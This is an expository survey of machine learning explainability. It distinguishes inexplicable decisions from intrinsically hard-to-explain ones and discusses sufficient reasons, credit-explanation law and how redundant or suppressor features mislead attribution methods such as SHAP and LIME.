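# Inexplicable and intrinsically hard-to-explain decisions of machine learning classifiers: how to tell them apart

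## Why can a correct decision be hard to explain?

A machine learning classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It uses patterns in past examples, whereas an older kind of program would follow rules written by people. Spam filters are classifiers, as are many systems that read medical scans or score credit applications. A good classifier gives the right answer most of the time, but the people affected by its decisions usually want a reason too, and even the engineers who built the larger systems may not have one.

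Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a mortgage lender to illustrate the difficulty. The lender's classifier uses a hundred features, or input variables, such as income and years in the current job, to approve or refuse each applicant. The classifier is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each feature or internal unit counts. If an applicant asks for the reason behind her result, the lender could give her all hundred features and all the weights, which would be exact but useless to her. It could instead name the one or two features that counted most. She could understand that explanation, but it would be inaccurate because the other features also contributed, and a classifier that used only the top two might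 have reached a different answer.

To pick the top two, the lender needs an attribution for each feature, a score for how much that feature contributed to the decision. In the simplest classifiers, the program multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the hundred products and approves the loan if the total passes a threshold, so each product can serve as that feature's attribution. If the hundred products were about equal, the top two would account for about 2% of the total. A neural network has no single product for each feature, because a feature's effect passes through several layers of units and may depend on other features' values.

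Yampolskiy argues that certain decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. He bases this partly on an argument from data compression. He is thinking mainly of superintelligent systems, and he grants that a tic-tac-toe program is perfectly explainable. The mortgage example alone supports less than this, because 98 features can contribute to a score without the decision needing all of them. An applicant whose income far exceeds the loan might get it whatever the rest of her file contained, and then her income alone is what computer scientists call a sufficient reason. Some of the features may also carry the same information.

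### Two diagnoses

Two correct decisions can have similar lists of attributions even when only one has a simple explanation. Suppose two lenders each use a classifier with a hundred features, and each classifier correctly approves a loan. At the first lender, most of the features reflect income, such as salary, tax paid, monthly deposits and credit card limit. The classifier spreads its weights thinly over them, so every attribution is tiny, but the applicant got the loan because she earns enough to repay it. At the second lender, the attributions could be just as small, but repayment depends on combinations of features. A short time in the current job is a bad sign in a fifty-year-old and means little in a recent graduate, except in certain trades or when the loan is small. There are hundreds of such conditions, and leaving out any of them would make some decisions wrong.

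Two working definitions keep these cases apart:

- An *inexplicable decision* is a correct decision whose reason lies hidden behind redundant or entangled variables, though a short account of it may exist.
- An *intrinsically hard-to-explain decision* is a correct decision for which every accurate account is too long or intricate for people, because the task demands it.

Redundancy means more than one feature carries the same information about the class, as salary and tax paid do. The credit for a decision is then spread over these features, so none looks decisive. Entanglement means variables are so mixed, by correlation in the data or inside the network, that nobody can interpret or change one on its own. For example, a single unit in a hidden layer might respond to income and age together, so its activation does not represent either one separately.

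Neither definition is standard. In everyday use, "inexplicable" covers both cases. KMWorld's *Artificial intuition*, a magazine column, describes some machine learning output as "both correct and inexplicable" and gives the number of dimensions as a common cause, which would fit either lender. Scholars also classify opacity in different ways, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) presents several rival schemes. Jenna Burrell traces opacity to scale and complexity, to technical illiteracy, or to corporate and state secrecy. Cynthia Rudin separates models that are too complex for anyone to understand from models that are merely proprietary, and Boge separates how a network learns from what it learns. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a distinction similar to Boge's, between opacity of the prediction and opacity of the learning process.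 The schemes that include complexity treat it as a single category, which would include both lenders.

The closest idea to the intrinsically hard case comes from a distinction that the computational psychologist David Marr drew in 1977, which Zerilli revives in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. Some phenomena can be explained by analysing the task systematically. Others depend on many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr thought that when a phenomenon is too complex even for a theory of that kind, researchers have to give up hope of understanding it fully.

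### Task, function and encoding

Marr was writing about phenomena, but Zerilli applies the idea to kinds of model, and a model's kind doesn't determine whether the distinction it has learned is hard to explain. He grades systems by how well a person can understand their workings. A simple linear regression is *fathomable* because a person can hold all of it in mind at once. Long rule lists and random forests (collections of decision trees) are *intelligible* because a person can inspect them piece by piece. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, are only *tractable* because every step can be computed but the steps have no readable meaning. Zerilli puts humans in this class as well. A convolutional network trained to tell black squares from white ones would also belong to it, even though the difference between black and white squares is not hard to explain.

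A classifier's task, function and encoding can each be simple or complex. The *task* is the true relation between inputs and right answers, such as which borrowers will repay. The *function* is the relation the model has learned, meaning the answer it returns for every possible input. The *encoding* is the way the model's weights compute that function. Two networks with quite different weights can return the same answer to every input, so one function has many encodings, some much easier to read than others.

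| Task | Learned function | Example with a simple encoding | Example with a complex encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | A one-line rule: approve if income is at least three times the repayment | A network with many thousands of weights that computes the same rule |
| Simple | Complex | An overgrown list of if-then rules that also captures accidents of past applications | A network that has absorbed the same accidents |
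| Complex | Simple | A three-question lending rule, right for most applicants and wrong for the rest | A large image classifier that relies on one shortcut, such as snow in the background |
| Complex | Complex | A chess endgame tablebase, a plain list of every position with a few pieces and its outcome | A large network that recognises faces |

The clearest source of inexplicable decisions is the network that computes the one-line rule, because a short account exists but is not apparent from the weights. The network that has absorbed accidents of its training data is harder to classify. Its function has no short description, but a different model could do the task more simply. Decisions are intrinsically hard to explain only where task and function are both complex, and even there some are not, since the decision on an easy applicant can have a short reason even when lending in general is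 hard. Face recognition's place in the table is only presumed. Yampolskiy points out that people cannot say how they recognise a face, but that would also be true if a short account existed and nobody had found it.

The tablebase shows that a readable encoding can explain little. Anyone can look up a position and find that White wins, but the tablebase lacks a shorter account of why some positions win and others do not. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about networks. In principle, an engineer can convert one into a large decision tree of "if" statements, but the result is readable without being understandable. The conversion changes only how the function is encoded.

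Writers on interpretability often conflate these levels. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) holds that a highly complex model is uninterpretable by definition, and derives from this a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions that a type of model can approximate. But expressivity is a property of the type of model, so a network that could have learned a very complicated function may have learned a simple one. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review of the same field, reports many such cases and attributes them to training mechanisms that steer deep networks towards simple representations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a toy example in which adding parameters makes the algorithm simpler. It presents the example as a suggestion, not a proof, but one such case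 is enough to show that the number of weights is a poor measure of how complicated a model's procedure is.

A complex encoding is still hard to deal with. The weights of a trained network are open to inspection, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes, but nobody can survey them. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) adds that the network develops its algorithm by itself during training, so there is no design document to consult, and it remains unclear how the weights carry out whatever algorithm the network has learned.

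Changing the encoding can still help a great deal. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) describes a thermostat with 100 knobs, of which some unknown set controls the room temperature on any given day of the year. To understand it fully, a user would have to try every configuration, which would take 2<sup>100</sup> trials, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, even if each knob had only two positions. The paper proposes to re-parametrise the model by mapping the raw variables to higher-level concepts and breaking the function into a mixture of simple ones, so that the user has to attend to only one knob at any moment. The paper claims that the model can still represent everything it could before. This would nearly solve the problem for the first lender's classifier, since dozens of features would collapse into "income". The second lender would gain less. If the link between days and knobs followed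 no pattern, the user of the new thermostat would still have to learn 365 separate facts.

### Inscrutable and nonintuitive rules

The best-known attempt to divide up the problem is a law paper, Selbst and Barocas's *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). It first sets aside secrecy and the need for technical training, on the ground that both also complicate many decisions made without machine learning. It then identifies two properties it considers distinctive. The first is that rules can be *inscrutable*, meaning so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot inspect them in practice. The test is whether a person can work out the model's outputs from its inputs in their head. This is harder when the model has many variables, or when their effects are nonlinear, change direction or jump suddenly.

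A rule is *nonintuitive* when anyone can read it but nobody can give a sensible reason why it holds. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose the shoes to advertise to a person by the fruit that person eats for breakfast. They also cite a real credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 for between six months and a year and five months, and 27 for between a year and a half and three years and five months. They needed at least seven and a half years at the same address to get 39 points again. Selbst and Barocas present the system as an example of complexity, and the system as a whole was complex. The residence rule by itself fits in a few lines, but it is hard to see why a newcomer should score better than someone who has stayed three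 years.

This distinction is separate from the one between inexplicable and intrinsically hard decisions. Both of the imagined lenders' classifiers are inscrutable as they stand, because a model is inscrutable if a person who opens it can't understand it, whatever the cause. They differ only when somebody tries to simplify them. Suppose an analyst strips the redundancy out of an inexplicable decision and finds a one-line reason. The reason may be an ordinary one, such as income, but if it is breakfast fruit, the decision has gone from inscrutable to nonintuitive. An intrinsically hard decision can't be reduced to a short reason, and Selbst and Barocas remark that there can be nothing intuitive about a model that resists all interrogation. Finding a short reason is therefore sometimes only part of explaining a decision. Selbst and Barocas argue that inscrutability calls for a sensible description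 of the rules, while nonintuitiveness calls for an account of why the rules are what they are, which has to come from how people built the model.

### What depends on the diagnosis

If a simple reason exists, it is worth spending money and effort to find it. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were black boxes nobody could open. Anyone who mistakes a tangled encoding for a complex task will accept that view too early. The Rashomon set, discussed in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), gives a statistical reason to search as well. It contains all models of a given kind whose accuracy is close to the best. The importance of a feature can vary from one model in the set to another, so attributions from the model a lender trained may not hold for the others, and the lender may be able to use a more readable one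 instead.

If the task itself is complex, the same search wastes time and may do harm by turning up a neat but false reason. We can still explain the decision partially and test how the classifier behaves. Zerilli argues that a partial explanation, in terms of reasons and goals, is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. In his view, it must track the system's behaviour but need not reproduce the underlying computation. That seems right for many everyday decisions, but an explanation that fits the ordinary cases can fail for the unusual applicant who asks for one.

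Lenders already face this choice by law. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", but that the lender must not leave out any principal reason. The lender must also give the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit. When features are redundant, a lender could keep the list both short and complete by reporting "income" once in place of thirty proxies, but it could not do this for a task that needs hundreds of conditions. Four reasons can be too few even for a very simple rule. Selbst and Barocas describe Taylor's hypothetical scoring system, which adds points for eight features. If an applicant falls one point short, all eight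 could be principal reasons, because a better value on any of them would have changed the result.

In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reported its ruling in the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated his credit standing too low. The court held that handing over the algorithm is not an intelligible explanation. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that the court found even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure insufficient. The court suggested that the company could instead show the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This tests the classifier's behaviour, and a company can do it whether the task is simple or complex. But redundant features can make the test misleading. If thirty features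 stand in for income, changing only one of them will hardly move the score, and the customer may conclude that income made no difference.

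## How short can the reason for a weighted decision be?

A short list of features cannot reproduce the mortgage applicant's whole score, but it can explain the decision if those features are enough to determine the outcome. Researchers in formal explainability, which seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees, have defined this weaker requirement precisely.

Let M be a classifier with d features, each equal to 0 or 1, and let x be an input. A set S of features is a *sufficient reason* for the decision M(x) if M(z) = M(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S. This means that changing the features outside S, in any combination, does not change the decision. The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so we ask how small S can be.

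A *probabilistic sufficient reason* relaxes the requirement that every completion get the same decision as x. S is a δ-sufficient reason if Pr[M(z) = M(x)] ≥ δ, where z keeps the values of x on the features in S and has each other feature set by a fair coin toss. Setting δ = 1 gives the exact definition. With δ = 0.95, up to 5% of the random completions may get a different decision.

### One feature or 251

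*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows that the relaxation can shorten a reason enormously. Its example is a classifier with 1,000 binary inputs, where the first has a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 have a weight of 1 each. The classifier approves when the weighted total is at least 1,250. Suppose an applicant has a 1 for every input, for a total of 1,999. An exact reason for her approval must include the first feature, because the others add up to only 999. It must also include at least 250 of the others, for a minimum of 251 features, because the total must reach 1,250 even if every feature left out is 0.

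If the reason keeps only the first feature, the approval stands as long as at least 250 of 999 coins come up heads. The average is 499.5 heads with a standard deviation of about 16, so a failure would lie almost 16 standard deviations below the average. Subercaseaux and colleagues put the probability of the same decision above 0.999999. This is a cautious figure, because the chance of failure is below 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound. The other 250 features in the exact reason are needed only for combinations that coin tosses would practically never produce.

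The same classifier can refuse applicants for reasons of very different lengths. An applicant with a 0 for the first feature can't score more than 999, so that 0 is an exact reason for refusing her. Another applicant may have a 1 there but fewer than 250 other 1s. Her shortest exact reason is 750 zeros, because with only 749 of them fixed, the remaining features could still raise her score to the threshold. The shortest exact reason therefore has 1 or 750 features for a refusal, and 251 for an acceptance.

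### A one-sentence rule with long reasons

The approval in the thousand-input example has a short probabilistic reason because one weight dominates. Without such a weight, the reasons stay long even for a very simple rule. Suppose a majority classifier has 101 inputs of equal weight and approves if at least 51 of them are 1. For an applicant whose inputs are all 1, any 51 features form an exact reason. No 50 do, because the other 51 might all be 0. There are therefore about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> shortest reasons, one for each way to choose 51 features from 101, and there is no basis for calling any one of them the real reason.

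If an explanation fixes k features at 1, the approval stands when at least 51 − k of the remaining 101 − k coins come up heads. The binomial distribution gives these probabilities exactly:

| Features fixed | Probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 15 | 94.7% |
| 16 | 95.9% |
| 21 | 99.1% |
| 37 | 99.9999% |
| 51 | 100% |

A 95% reason therefore needs 16 features. The majority classifier needs 37 features to meet the one-in-a-million standard, which a single feature easily met in the thousand-input example.

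Sixteen features are probably too many for a person to keep in mind, and 51 certainly are. But the rule, "approve if more than half the inputs are 1", is only one sentence long. Anyone who knows the rule and the applicant's tally has a complete explanation. A sufficient reason can't express this explanation because it can list only the values of individual features, not a tally. A complicated rule can also produce a decision with a short reason, as with the mortgage applicant whose high income is reason enough for approval. The length of the reason for one decision doesn't measure the complexity of the rule, so a long reason is poor evidence that a decision is intrinsically hard to explain.

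### Does leaving features out make an explanation inaccurate?

Yampolskiy argued that a short explanation must be inaccurate because the features it omits contributed too. In both approvals above, every feature contributed. The first feature of the thousand-input classifier supplies only half of the applicant's total, yet it almost determines the decision. In the majority example, 16 features supply about 16% of the total and preserve the decision 96% of the time. An exact reason with 51 features omits 50 that also contributed. Those 50 only raised a total that was already high enough, and the decision can't change while the other 51 stay as they are, so the reason is still accurate.

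So the argument fails in general, but it holds for the case Yampolskiy had in mind, a list of one or two features. Two features of the majority classifier give the right decision 58% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. If a lender weighted a hundred features about equally, the two "main" reasons it gave would likewise tell the applicant very little. A short list can capture much more of a decision when the weights are very unequal.

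Even where one weight dominates, a short reason can leave out how close the decision was. Suppose an applicant to the thousand-input lender has a 1 for the first feature and exactly 250 other 1s. She is approved, but changing any of her 1s to a 0 would have led to refusal. The first feature is still a 0.999999-sufficient reason for her approval, because the definition replaces her other values with coin tosses and ignores how close she came to refusal. The exact reason, with all 251 features, is much more informative for her.

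### Finding the shortest reason for a linear model

With 1,000 features there are far too many sets to try one by one. For a linear model, which compares a weighted total with a threshold, Subercaseaux and colleagues show that a greedy method works. It gives feature i the score

s<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> · (2x<sub>i</sub> − 1) · (2M(x) − 1),

where w<sub>i</sub> is the feature's weight. The first bracket is +1 if the feature equals 1 and −1 if it equals 0. The second is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. A positive score therefore means that the feature's actual value pushed towards the actual decision. The method ranks the features by score and adds them from the top until the probability of the same decision reaches δ. The authors prove that no smaller set would do. The proof relies on the fair coins: since every unfixed feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, only the size and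 direction of its weight can make it more or less worth fixing.

Their small example has five inputs with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and a threshold of 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6, so the classifier approves it. The five scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. The third feature scores 3 even though its value is 0, because a 1 there would have lowered the total by 3. The classifier approves a random input 1/4 of the time when no features are fixed. Fixing the first feature raises this to 1/2, adding the third raises it to 7/8, and adding the fourth makes approval certain. The next best pair of features gives 5/8.

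Adding a feature can also weaken a reason. If the explanation fixes the first feature and then the second, which has a negative score, the probability of approval falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The second feature was 0 in the input, but that value counted against the decision.

Computing the probability exactly means counting completions, which is intractable in general even for linear models. But the program can easily estimate it by filling in the missing features at random many times and counting how often the decision stays the same. About 26,500 random completions are enough to come within one percentage point of the true value with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Because the probabilities never fall as the method works down the ranking, the program can find the cut-off by repeated halving, in about ten steps for 1,000 features.

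Sampling can still fail if the true probability for some set is almost exactly δ, because no reasonable number of samples can then show whether it is above or below δ. The algorithm usually avoids this by picking its target at random from a small interval around δ. The authors argue that a customer who asked for a 95% reason would hardly mind getting a 94.9997% one. A lender that must not overstate its guarantee can aim slightly above 95%.

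The method is efficient in theory but still slow. The paper calls it computationally expensive at 500 features with an interval of ±0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. Those settings require more than a hundred million random completions at each step, according to the paper's formula. The paper also proves that a slightly higher δ can sometimes make the shortest reason many times longer, so the length of a "95% reason" may depend a good deal on the choice of 95%.

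### Hard to find, however short

Finding the smallest exact reason for a decision is unusually easy for linear models. For a single decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of tests to reach a class, a 2020 result showed that the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves it in reasonable time for every large tree, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For neural networks the problem is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-hard, which researchers believe is harder still.

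Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extend these results to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* They prove that finding the smallest exact reason is as hard for ensembles of trees or linear models as it is for neural networks. The problem remains hard even when the member models are tiny, and two linear models are enough to make it intractable. Several kinds of explanation are easier to find for ensembles with only a few trees.

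Even additive models, which many practitioners consider readable because each input has its own effect on the total, are not always easy to explain. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports that finding the smallest reason takes polynomial time when each input has a small fixed set of possible values. On continuous inputs, the problem stays easy if the effects are smooth curves called splines, but becomes intractable if a neural network or a boosted set of trees computes each effect.

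The problem remains hard even when a small chance of error is allowed. Subercaseaux and colleagues summarise results from 2022 and 2023 showing that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can find the smallest probabilistic reason for a single tree's decision, or even approximate it well. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) attribute much of the difficulty to the effect in the five-input example, where adding a true fact lowered the probability. Because of this effect, an algorithm that removes features one at a time may stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, even though a much smaller subset would also be a reason.

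The same paper finds that the problem is easier for the classifier as a whole than for a single decision. A global probabilistic reason is a set of features that fixes the decision with probability δ on average over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers that average. For any classifier, including a neural network, an algorithm can therefore find in polynomial time a global reason from which no feature can be removed, if it computes the probabilities over a fixed dataset. This would help a regulator who wants to know which features a lender relies on, but explaining one applicant's refusal is still the hard problem.

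Reasons that are hard to compute need not be long. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study how the difficulty of finding a reason depends on its size. For one tree, a program can quickly check whether a given set of features is a reason, but there may be many sets to search. With 100 features there are about 3.9 million sets of four and 17 trillion sets of ten, and their results make it unlikely that any algorithm avoids this kind of growth. For ensembles of trees, the problem is intractable even when the permitted size is a fixed constant. The number of candidate sets is then manageable, but confirming any one of them may mean ruling out exponentially many ways to fill in the remaining features.

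The majority classifier is the opposite case, since its reasons have 51 features but are easy to write down immediately. These hardness results all concern the worst case, and a particular classifier may be much easier. Failing to find a short reason after a long search therefore does not show that none exists.

### Unneeded conditions in decision trees

In a decision tree, the path of conditions from the top of the tree to the answer is always a sufficient reason for the decision, so one can be found without the search, but it is often longer than necessary. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this with a rule that answers yes if at least one of m inputs is 1. A tree for this rule has to test the inputs one after another. If only the last one tested is 1, the path contains m conditions, m − 1 zeros followed by a 1, although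 the final condition alone is an exact reason. Every tree that computes the rule correctly has such a path, whatever order it tests the inputs in.

The paper also examines trees that two learning programs built from public datasets. The programs were Interpretable AI, which aims at readable trees, and an older one called ITI. The Interpretable AI trees were limited to six levels. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unneeded condition. Those paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs. In the Interpretable AI tree for a lending dataset, 73% of the paths had unneeded conditions, and on average a quarter of the conditions in those paths were unneeded. Trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree did no better, with unneeded conditions in 55% to 75% of their paths. In one of these trees,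 a path with five features could be reduced to an exact reason with two.

Much deeper trees gave more extreme cases. One path of length 40 in a tree for thyroid data reduced to a reason with five or six features. Part of that reduction may come from repeated tests of the same feature, which the authors report in the ITI trees.

An algorithm can remove the unneeded conditions quickly. It drops one condition at a time, checks whether the input could now end up in a different class, and puts the condition back if it could. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. The result has no unneeded conditions but may not be the shortest reason, because a different set of features could be smaller, and finding the smallest set is NP-hard. Still, the experiments show that even in some of the most readable classifiers available, many decisions have simpler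 reasons than the length of their paths suggests.

### Applicants are not coin tosses

The main weakness of the probabilistic guarantee is its assumption that the unlisted features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a bank customer who receives a 95% reason for her refusal, which they take to mean that 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be refused. But under their definition, the 95% refers to random strings of 0s and 1s, so it holds for applicants only if they resemble such strings.

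A short reason can lose its guarantee when the input probabilities change. In the thousand-input example, the first feature preserves the approval with probability above 0.999999 if the 999 small inputs are independent fair coins. If each of them equals 1 for only a fifth of applicants, still independently, that probability falls below 0.0001. In the majority example, the probability for the 16-feature reason falls from 96% to about 2% if each remaining input equals 1 with probability 0.3. Correlations between inputs could raise or lower these probabilities.

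The greedy method depends on the same assumption. If nearly every applicant has a heavily weighted feature, mentioning it adds little to an explanation, and a rarer feature with less weight may be more useful. Ranking features by score doesn't account for this. Subercaseaux and colleagues say their argument fails when features have different probabilities, even if the features are still independent, and they leave that case open.

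Exact reasons don't require probabilities, but they must hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. This can make them longer than they need to be to cover all real applicants. One of the algorithms of Izza and colleagues can exclude impossible combinations if someone can write the rules that rule them out.

The 2026 definition by Bassan and colleagues allows any distribution of inputs, including one taken from past applications. The probability is then the share who got the same decision among past applicants with the same values on the listed features. This accounts for unequal odds and correlation, but each added feature leaves fewer matching records. If the only match is the applicant's own file, the probability is 100%, however little the reason explains.

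## How do redundant and correlated inputs hide a simple reason?

Real applicants differ from coin tosses partly because many of their features measure the same thing. In the simplest case, a lender stores each applicant's income twice, as a monthly figure and as an annual figure. After rescaling, both features have the same value, u. A linear classifier then computes w<sub>1</sub>u + w<sub>2</sub>u = (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>)u, and the training data determine only the sum of the two weights. If the best sum is 4, the weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (10, −6) give every applicant the same score. Someone who used the weights as attributions would conclude from the first pair that annual income doesn't matter, and from the last that a high annual income counts against the applicant.

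Most training programs also penalise large weights, and this penalty may determine how the weight is split between the inputs. *Ridge* training adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error that the program minimises, while *lasso* training adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values.

| Weights | Sum of squares (ridge) | Sum of absolute values (lasso) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 16 | 4 |
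| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 and −6 | 136 | 16 |

Ridge always splits the weight evenly between the two copies. Lasso rules out negative weights here, but its penalty is the same for every other split, so the result depends on the details of the algorithm, and one copy may get all the weight. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) notes this outcome for lasso and adds that a random forest may use two copies equally often and so divide the importance between them.

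*Leave-one-out importance* does not use the classifier's weights. An analyst removes a feature, retrains the classifier and records how much accuracy it loses. Suppose the lender's classifier is right for 90% of applicants, but would be right for only 50% without any information on income. Removing monthly income alone does not lower accuracy, because annual income is still there, and the same is true in reverse. Both features therefore score zero, but an analyst who removed both because of their scores would lower accuracy by 40 percentage points.

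*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The analyst adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's gain. With two copies of income, whichever comes first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 20. With thirty copies, each gets 1.3. If the lender also has a repayment history that adds 5 points wherever it comes in the order, its Shapley value is 5, almost four times that of any income feature, although income as a whole adds eight times as much. The thirty small values still add up to 40, but the analyst has to know which features belong together.

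### A useful feature with no information about the class

Duplicates make a real reason look small. Correlation can also make a feature look important when it has no relation to the class at all. Suppose a class is either +1 or −1, and a classifier has two features:

x<sub>1</sub> = signal + noise, x<sub>2</sub> = noise.

Suppose x<sub>1</sub> is a signal plus noise, and x<sub>2</sub> is the same noise alone. The signal equals the class, +1 or −1, and the noise is random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The best classifier is right 69% of the time with x<sub>1</sub> alone and can only guess with x<sub>2</sub> alone. With both, the weights (1, −1) give x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> = signal, and every decision is correct. If x<sub>1</sub> is 3, for example, the class is +1 when x<sub>2</sub> is 2 and −1 when x<sub>2</sub> is 4. Here x<sub>2</sub> is a *suppressor variable*,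 a feature that is unrelated to the class but that the model uses to cancel noise in another feature.

Its weight is as large as that of the informative feature, and would be −3 if the lender recorded x<sub>2</sub> in units three times as big. Leave-one-out importance is 31 points for the suppressor and 50 for x<sub>1</sub>, and the Shapley values are about 15 and 35. All these scores correctly show that the classifier depends on x<sub>2</sub>, but they don't show that x<sub>2</sub> predicts the class by itself.

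Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker. A clinician who sees a high attribution for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. The true reason is simply that the marker is high for a person of this sex, but separate attributions for marker and sex don't show that.

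The direction of the effect can also mislead. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. The expected reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, with random variation of about 10. The model assumes that 15% of patients have diabetes. By Bayes' rule, a reading of 130 after 30 grams means a 97% chance of diabetes. After 110 grams, the same reading means a chance of about 1 in 11,000, because breakfast accounts for it. Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as lowering the chance of diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit. Martin and Haufe remove the effect by computing each feature's contribution as if an experimenter had set the other features, whereas the usual method treats them as observed. A glucose level set by an experimenter gives no information about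 diabetes, so breakfast no longer affects the prediction and gets a score of zero. The correction requires the analyst to know what causes what, which generally cannot be determined from the data alone.

### How often do attribution methods mark suppressors?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this on artificial images, where they knew which pixels were related to the class. They generated 100 sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, at five signal strengths. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covered the whole image. A good classifier needs the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left, but nothing in the right half is related to the class. Their linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength.

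They then applied about fifteen attribution methods, counting variants. In the dataset they show in detail, ten of these marked the upper right corner as important even at the strongest signal. These included the model's own weights, LIME (which fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input), SHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values) and permutation importance (which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the classifier performs). Some methods gave the distractor's corner much more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

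Each method was scored across all 100 datasets on how reliably it ranked signal pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6. The four methods that came close to 1 all use the correlations in the training data. Two of the four also produce a map for each image, but these maps closely matched the average map and barely resembled the image itself. They located the signal well in general but gave the user little information about the individual decision.

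The result does not depend on small samples. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives exact scores for a two-feature problem like the one above. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients (which add up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input), permutation importance and partial dependence plots all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The suppressor's weight divided by the informative feature's weight is −c·s<sub>1</sub>/s<sub>2</sub>, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If c is 0.8 and s<sub>1</sub> is three times s<sub>2</sub>, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in absolute value as the informative feature's, so keeping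 only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

### Reducing the false attributions

For linear models, a simple correction called Pattern replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example, the output is the signal. Its covariance is 1 with x<sub>1</sub> and zero with x<sub>2</sub>, which is pure noise.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this to nonlinear classifiers. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the classifier around the input, as LIME does. It then applies the approximation to training examples and computes how each feature varies with the approximation's output, giving the most weight to examples near the input. In one test, two features carried hidden signals contaminated by noise, and a third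 carried only the noise. The class was the sign of the product of the two signals. LIME, a version of SHAP and gradients gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

On larger artificial images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when shapes could appear anywhere on a correlated background, two plain edge detectors, which don't use the classifier at all, did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines, and the detectors did fail on brain scans with artificial lesions. A more serious limit for practical use is that they tuned every method against the known right answers, which a hospital or lender doesn't have. PatternLocal also needs enough training data similar to the case being explained.

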